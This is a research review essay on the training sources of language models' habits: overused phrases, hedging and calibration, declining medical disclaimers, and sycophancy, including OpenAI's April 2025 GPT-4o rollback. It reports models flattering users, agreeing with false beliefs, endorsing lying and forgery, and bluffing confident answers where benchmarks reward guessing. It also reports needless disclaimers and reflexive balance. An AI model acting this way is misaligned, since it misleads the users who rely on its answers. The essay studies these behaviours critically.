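The phrase "rather than" has become more common in research papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found it 0.13 times per 1,000 words in computational linguistics papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. They then had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. When given the 2019 titles and abstracts, GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words and GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, so the habit is fairly new in models.

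The same experiment included three checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the 2019 papers, its rate was 0.04 after SFT, 0.09 after DPO and 0.04 after reinforcement learning. For papers from 2026, the rate fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.22 after DPO. Preference tuning therefore did not create the habit in this model. Yet Zamaraeva and colleagues also examined four open preference datasets, including the one used for Tülu 3, and report that both raters and open reward models favour the construction. Training on ratings that favour a construction evidently doesn't always make a model use it more, at least when a small model writes short papers.

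The UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from models that received randomly chosen instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Models used "rather than" more often when told to be honest. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the instruction caused the increase, but it shows the effect of a prompt, not of a stage of training.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit is a side effect of judging answers one pair at a time. Two of them labelled hundreds of uses of "rather than" without knowing the source, and each found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. But a 2026 paper uses the phrase about eight times, so by their estimate roughly half of these papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader. A rater who sees a single short answer would usually see one harmless contrast and might even give it credit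 for precision. The irritation builds up over a longer text or many answers, so the ratings never reflect it.

### Blocking words and names

Developers can suppress a habit without knowing where it came from, as OpenAI did with its instruction about goblins. Antislop, which Paech and colleagues released in 2025, offers two other ways to do this. Its sampler blocks overused phrases as the model generates text and replaces them with other words, and its training method makes the model less likely to produce them. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the training method removes about 90 per cent of the unwanted tokens and reduces quality by less than 1 per cent. Most users of commercial models can use neither, because the sampler needs access to the model's token probabilities and the training method needs access to its parameters.

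A user can put a list of banned words in the prompt instead, but the model may just adopt new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied this with character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is how many have name $i$. If 30 out of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 70 each have a unique name, the result is (30 × 29)/(100 × 99), or 8.8 per cent. If a ban on Elara turns all 30 into Lyra, a count of banned names falls to zero but this measure stays at 8.8 per cent. Lists of banned names did shift the repetition to new names. They also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries, because the models began to invent names.

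The method that worked best has the model write the story with placeholders, then suggest several sets of names with a probability for each. A program chooses between the sets, favouring names that the model has not used much before. Set $i$, with stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and a total score $s_i$ for past use of its names, is selected with probability

$$P(i) \propto \hat{p}_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

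where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. With the strictest version, the average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets of names separately from the story, which alone cut repetition by 89 per cent. Keeping track of past names brought the reduction to 95 per cent.

Constructions are harder to ban than names because people need them. Almost half of commercial models' uses of "not X, but Y" in Mandarin served a purpose, and a filter would remove those too. Boggia therefore recommends aiming for the human rate in each genre. In Italian, a one-line instruction cut use of the construction by half to nearly three-quarters. A small add-on trained with SFT removed almost all of it, and Boggia could scale the add-on down until the rate matched human writers' rate.

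A model can also shift from one construction to another. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell slightly from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues compared individual sentences, they found that the model seldom replaced one form directly with the other.

### Comparing the five cases

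The evidence for each possible source varies a good deal from case to case:

| Habit | Training text | Example answers | Ratings and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | Rare in likely sources | Not tested separately | Slight and uncertain preference among raters |
| Goblins | Not examined | Many in GPT-5.5's SFT data | A reward favoured them |
| Lighthouses | Rare in books and web fiction | In 3% of SFT stories | In 8% of chosen DPO stories; rejected ones not counted |
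| Em dashes | Markdown theory untested | Not tested separately | DPO increased them in one open recipe |
| "Not X, but Y" | Promotional text not measured | Small, fragile increases | Most reward models favour it; no clear effect in preference data |

Web text alone does not explain any of these habits. It is a poor match for models' use of "delves" and the name Elias. Two theories give it a larger role, tracing em dashes to markdown and "not X, but Y" to promotional writing, but nobody has checked either against a corpus.

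The evidence is strongest for rewards, but mainly for goblins and em dashes, where researchers could examine the reward or preference data and follow its effect on the model. The example answers used in SFT may matter more than they appear to, because neither Juzek and Ward nor Freeburg tested a model that had been through SFT but not preference tuning. OpenAI searched its SFT data and found many goblins. The stages can also work together. In the goblin case, a reward made the word common and example answers passed it on, so someone looking for a single source could reach a different answer for each model in the series.

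Open training data lets researchers do more than count phrases, but only if the open model has the habit they want to explain. Tülu 3 rarely writes "rather than", and Llama's chat models wrote no em dashes in Freeburg's test, so neither can show how commercial models came to overuse the phrase or the dash. Lighthouse stories are the exception, because an OLMo 3 model writes them and its training data is public at every stage. Researchers could check which stories the data pairs with bare requests for a story, and compare the chosen stories with the rejected ones. They could also repeat post-training without the 3,053 stories that contain the stock words. If OLMo still wrote about Elias afterwards, those stories could not be the only source of the habit.

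## Hedging, disclaimers and expressed confidence

A model that overuses "tapestry" is merely annoying, but one that sounds sure when it is wrong can mislead people. Users complain that chat models state falsehoods with complete confidence, and also that they qualify everything. Part of the conflict comes from the word "hedging", which people use for at least three things:

- Doubt about a fact: "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain."
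- A protective disclaimer: "I'm not a doctor, so please consult one before changing your dose."
- Neutrality on a contested question: "Supporters of rent control say it protects tenants, while critics say it discourages building."

Expressions of doubt, disclaimers and neutrality could each come from a different training pressure. Models can learn expressions of doubt from web text, and ratings or test scores can then make them rarer or more common. Disclaimers probably come mostly from post-training, since Lin and colleagues found safety warnings among the text that tuning had made more likely. Neutrality can come from a company's rules, if the people who write or rate example answers follow them. The rent-control sentence has no "may" or "perhaps", so a count of hedges would miss it.

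### How often people and models hedge

These are rates of hedges per 1,000 words:

| Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 21.3 | 7.5 (GPT-4) |
| Remarks guiding a design meeting | about 25 | about 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Reports by teams of AI agents | | 3.3 to 5.0 |

Each study used its own list of hedges, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

The essay figures come from *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026), which compared 145 essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4 on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. GPT-4 also used fewer boosters (words such as "certainly" that strengthen a claim), with 3.1 per 1,000 words against the students' 9.9. Most of its claims were therefore plain statements, with no marker of doubt or certainty. The prompt asked for a persuasive style, which may have discouraged hedging.

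The students may not be an ideal baseline either. They used 37.6 markers of stance (hedges, boosters, expressions of attitude and references to themselves) per 1,000 words, while Hyland (2023), in *Changing Times; Changing Texts*, found about 30 in research articles from 2015. GPT-4 used 12.3, well below both. Academic habits also change. Between 1965 and 2015, hedges became 36 per cent rarer in applied linguistics and 21 per cent rarer in sociology, but 14 per cent more common in biology.

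*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* provides estimates for speech. It counted 116 hedges in the human remarks and 94 in the model's much longer ones. The difference was statistically weak, and most remarks had no hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people trying to persuade quiz-takers also hedged more often than models doing the same job, by roughly 40 per cent.

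In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) compared newspapers, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers, and found that the mix of expressions of doubt and certainty varied between them. The figure 100% was especially common in newspapers, which often quote people who are absolutely certain.

A model's workflow may also affect how much it hedges. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), reports had 3.3 hedges per 1,000 words when the writing agent produced a single draft, and 5.0 when a hierarchical team could send drafts back for revision.

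### Do raters dislike doubt?

The best-known evidence comes from models that are now old. For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families in 2023. Without special instructions, only 5 per cent of answers expressed any doubt or certainty. When prompts asked for reasoning, a level of certainty or both, 20 per cent of answers expressed certainty and 14 per cent expressed doubt. The confident answers were right 53 per cent of the time and the doubtful ones 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

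The researchers compared three GPT-3 models to find where this confidence came from. The base and SFT versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. They then examined the preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have penalised doubt without rewarding explicit certainty.

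Plain texts had only a small advantage in the data, but the reward model scored plain openings much higher than doubtful ones. Openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, and those such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 5.89 means the plain version should win 99.7 per cent of comparisons. Part of the exaggeration may come from the test, which scored openings with no answer after them.

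These datasets can't show that raters disliked doubt itself, because answers that express doubt are wrong more often and raters may have been rejecting the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to separating doubt from error by instructing models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of people rated the quality of the answers, another looked for errors and a third rated how assertive the answers were.

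Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, which doesn't establish which influenced the other. The error checks are stronger evidence. Compared with the researchers' own checks of a sample, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models copies of the same answer that differed only in the attached confidence score, which was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the original dataset marked the answer as rejected.

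Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein and colleagues tested five, four of them close to the state of the art, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. When they added the phrase to the correct answer, the models' accuracy in scoring that answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

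The method that Fein and colleagues used against length bias also reduces this bias fairly easily. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but they now scored hedged answers higher on those they had ranked incorrectly. Their average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1 per cent. The experiment did not include training a chat model on the corrected rewards, so it doesn't show whether users would see justified doubt more often.

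Raters may not be the only source of models' overconfidence. Ulmer and colleagues examined four SFT datasets and found that expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt in three of them. Many of the expressions were ambiguous, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on reward models.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers to which it gives 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

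$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90 per cent confidence to 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60 per cent confidence to the other 40, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 70 per cent, 20 points below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy equals its confidence. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

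A model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to its answer, or a figure it writes when asked how sure it is. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities were well calibrated on exam questions and that post-training made them less so. Leng and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause overconfidence by sharpening these probabilities. For example, training might turn a 70/30 split between two answers into 90/10, even though the first answer is no more likely to be correct.

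Stated confidence doesn't always follow the same pattern. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which RLHF made probabilities less calibrated but stated percentages better calibrated. Leng and colleagues found that models gave high confidence scores more often after RLHF or DPO than after SFT alone, and they conclude that RLHF worsens calibration. Their own results are more mixed, since ordinary RLHF lowered their Llama 3 model's calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons.

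The school maths results help explain this. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent after RLHF, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both calibration errors are almost equal to the share of wrong answers, as happens when a model expresses nearly full confidence every time. Its calibration improved because it got more answers right, but users could still learn almost nothing from its confidence about which answers were wrong.

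Fein and colleagues also tested how well reward models match confidence to correctness. For each correct answer, they checked which confidence label the model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high"), then compared this with whether the model could identify the correct answer. The best of the five models had a correlation of only 0.35. Removing another model's general preference for particular labels raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, so the bias had hidden some useful information.

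### Scores that reward guessing

Even unbiased raters might not be enough to prevent overconfidence, because many tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam on which a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

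Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 test questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, its expected score is 76, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited tests such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam all score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive if its checker does too.

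Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, since a few extra tests for false statements would leave the incentive in place. One way is to subtract $k$ points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. With $k$ at 1, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the example, the bluffing model would expect 52 points and the honest one would still get 70.

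This is an argument about incentives, and training the same model under both scoring rules would test it more directly. A reward that punishes errors can also encourage too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images, using a judge that compares factual claims. To stop models from avoiding the penalty for errors with "possibly" and "appears to be", it allows a few hedges, depending on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61 per cent of its original value.

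### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have become much rarer, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, each asked three times, and counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

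| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages combine very different rates. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of answers, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, never included one. Rates also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those on medication and drug interactions, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

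The study did not count advice to see a doctor. A model that stopped writing "I am an AI" but kept writing "ask your pharmacist" would therefore appear to have stopped cautioning users. The researchers also used the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any disclaimers caused by a consumer app's system prompt.

For questions about X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26 to 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image. Even if the other three 2025 models had included none, a simple average of the four would be about 10 per cent. The decline for images is probably real but smaller than they report.

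Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers in their answers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have removed warnings as they became more confident in their models, or users may have disliked the warnings. Companies have not published the training changes responsible, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Rules on even-handedness

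Companies publish some of what they want from their models on contested subjects. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view by default. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones fairly and give them attention according to their support and evidence. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested political questions and says that Claude should generally not volunteer its own opinions on them. Anthropic also warns against false balance.

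Under such rules, a model answers "Should the voting age be 16?" with the arguments on each side and "Do vaccines cause autism?" with a plain no. Developers can teach this through example answers, instructions to raters or a system prompt. But "supporters say, critics say" would fit thousands of requests, much like a compliment or a numbered list. A model that learns the pattern too broadly may apply it to a question with a clear answer, or to a user who has asked for a recommendation.

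The published rules show what the companies intend, but not how much of a model's neutrality comes from those rules. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing a model's answers to the same contested questions before and after training on the rules. Counting hedges would be of little use, because a balanced answer can consist entirely of plain statements about what each side believes.

### When models are too cautious and when they sound too sure

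The evidence that chat models are overconfident is strongest for questions with a checkable answer that the model doesn't know. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, which gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer.

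A model can sound sure without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. People relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time after plain openings such as "The answer is", about as often as after expressions of certainty. After expressions of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4's plain essays may therefore sound more confident than the students' essays, even though they contain fewer boosters.

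In a longer version of the game, five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds still lowered people's scores in the last 30, when the AI's expressed confidence was accurate again. People recovered fully from five needlessly doubtful answers.

The complaint that models hedge too much is more accurate for other requests. A user who wants a verdict on a political question may get a survey of opinions. Most of GPT-3.5's answers about mental health included a disclaimer, though the models of 2025 rarely added one. Longer prose can also sound tentative without marking any real uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) calls this "performed" hesitancy and notes that earlier research does not distinguish it from genuine doubt. If many of a model's hedges are performed, the model could seem too cautious even if it hedges less than people overall.

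A single answer can be overconfident and also carry a generic disclaimer. A reply about a medicine might state the wrong dose flatly and end with "everyone is different, so speak to a professional". The warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the reader find the mistake.

The social setting can change a model's hedging even when the question stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues asked commercial models 250 trivia questions while assigning the models roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. People also hedge more with their superiors, as politeness theory predicts, but a user who wants to know whether an answer is right needs the model's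 hedging to reflect the evidence. How well the models' expressed confidence matched their correctness varied drastically between roles.

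## Warmth, politeness and flattery

When a user shares a poem with a chat model, the model typically thanks them, calls the poem moving, suggests a few changes and offers to help with the next draft. If the user objects to one of the changes, the model often apologises.

Most of this is ordinary good manners, but it becomes a problem when the poem is bad or the objection is wrong. Researchers call unjustified agreement or praise "sycophancy". It differs from warmth, which is a matter of tone. "I'm so sorry you've had such a hard week, but that cheque is almost certainly a scam" is warm but not sycophantic. A curt "Yes, it's genuine" would be sycophantic if the user hoped the cheque was real.

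### Measuring tone and agreement

One measure of warmth uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how probable a text would be as the words of a friend or of a stranger. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used this measure, which in simplified form is

$$\text{warmth}(x) = \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{The friend said})}{p(x \mid \text{The stranger said})}$$

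A positive score means that the text sounds more like a friend. The score takes no account of whether the text is true.

Sycophancy is easy to measure when a question has a known answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Personal advice has no answer key. For this, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, used the idea of "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. It underlies the two wishes in Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, for approval and for freedom to act. GPT-4o labelled answers to 3,027 requests for advice, written by people and by eight models:

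| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

These rates show how models differ from human advisers, some of whom were very blunt. One adviser's answer to someone who felt that her boyfriend kept lying begins "End it." For the row on indirect language, GPT-4o gave each answer a single yes or no, so one "you might consider" in a long answer could be enough for a yes. The row therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-4's essays hedge less than students' essays.

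The same researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top comment blamed the poster, models still said the poster was not in the wrong 42 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. GPT-4o called one user's intention to clean up after a picnic "commendable", although the user had left their rubbish hanging on a tree.

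Rankings of models by sycophancy depend heavily on the test. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the least sycophantic here but the most sycophantic in an earlier study of factual questions. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between rankings of ten models in medical conversations where the user kept objecting.

### How ratings reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five early assistants (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

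"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings were responsible for sycophancy. The study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. It then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects.

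Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so persuasive writing is a better explanation for their errors than flattery.

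Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 trained on the reward model's scores, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so ratings were not the only source of the behavior.

A team at Meta argues that such studies can mistake justified agreement for flattery, since a user who is right deserves to hear it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They compared the chosen answers with the rejected ones in three collections:

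| Preference data | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, but the figures are less reassuring. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections. The formula for RLHF's optimum implies that, when $\beta$ is 0.1, that win rate multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35, unless the reward model learns to distinguish justified agreement from flattery.

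The choice of raters and their instructions probably matters a great deal. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values, raters chose the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often.

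AI raters can also make models more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. The team chose values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows a possible cause rather than a typical one.

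Some of the agreement arises after training. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than the same model does in a test without a profile.

### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set that included lying and forging a signature.

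Three experiments then measured the effect on people. Participants received either a reply that supported their side of a dispute or one that disapproved of what they had done.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
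| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare supported participants with criticised ones. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the support and how much from the criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified.

Agreement mattered much more than tone. A friendly, human-sounding style had no significant effect on either outcome, and neither did telling participants that an AI had written the reply.

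Participants also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the two experiments that compared only AI replies, they were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for similar advice. Training a model on such ratings therefore tends to make it more sycophantic, even if nobody intends this.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, after an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

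The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data, and a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the standard tests gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had probably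 helped cause it.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to delay one.

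The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

### Complaints about a colder model

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again and made GPT-5 friendlier. GPT-4o's tone was warmer, but it may also have agreed with users more, and the complaints don't establish which of these people missed.

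After the April rollback, OpenAI promised a choice of personalities, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The presets it introduced in 2025 included a friendly one, an efficient one and one called Nerdy. Nerdy's frequent mentions of goblins spread to answers outside that setting. A user who picks a friendly preset may also get more agreement.

### Training models to be warmer

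Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether chat models with a warmer tone make more errors and agree with users more. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies. In instructions reprinted in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), they told GPT-4o to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", adding reassurance and validating the user's feelings but keeping every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

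The published version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests. The increase was 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical exam questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it rose to 11.9 when the user sounded sad and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who felt down said that the Earth was flat, and the warm model replied, "You're right". The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worst combinations of model and question.

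Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so as a control Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, which changes a model less.

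Warm models also scored nearly as well as before on tests of general knowledge and school maths, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing tends to go with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns one may learn the other. This fits politeness theory, but they did not test it on training text.

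### Is warmth to blame?

The cold examples changed the tone too, so the study had no control that left the tone alone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added one. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations, either in the original wording or in a warm rewrite. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

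| Model and wording | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B, warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

The average loss is about 6 points with either wording. Shi and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the mismatch between long conversations and short test questions.

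That is a serious objection, but other results in the same paper suggest that warmth itself can reduce accuracy. A prompt asking for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent, and the mismatch can't explain this because the model had no extra training. But the effect varies between models and tasks. The same prompt raised Llama's maths score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent and halved its score on medical reasoning.

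Shi and colleagues also trained models to suit their tone to the task, for example by being direct about maths and warm when someone needed emotional support. In all six comparisons, these models did better than the uniformly warm ones on one of their tests, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

Some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. But general damage doesn't obviously explain why the gap widened when a user sounded sad. Training a model on the unaltered conversations and then testing it with the same sad messages would help settle this.

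### What developers want and what they get

Developers say they want both warmth and frankness. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec calls for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", while OpenAI says the same document explicitly discourages sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described a February 2025 revision as an attempt to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The GPT-4o update came two months later, so publishing a rule was evidently not enough to prevent sycophancy.

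Anthropic takes a similar position. Amanda Askell of Anthropic says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them. The company's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its ideals.

Anthropic has measured how often Claude is sycophantic when people ask it for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). These rates aren't comparable with the 51 per cent for Reddit disputes, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts in which readers had blamed the poster, whereas in ordinary conversations the user is often right.

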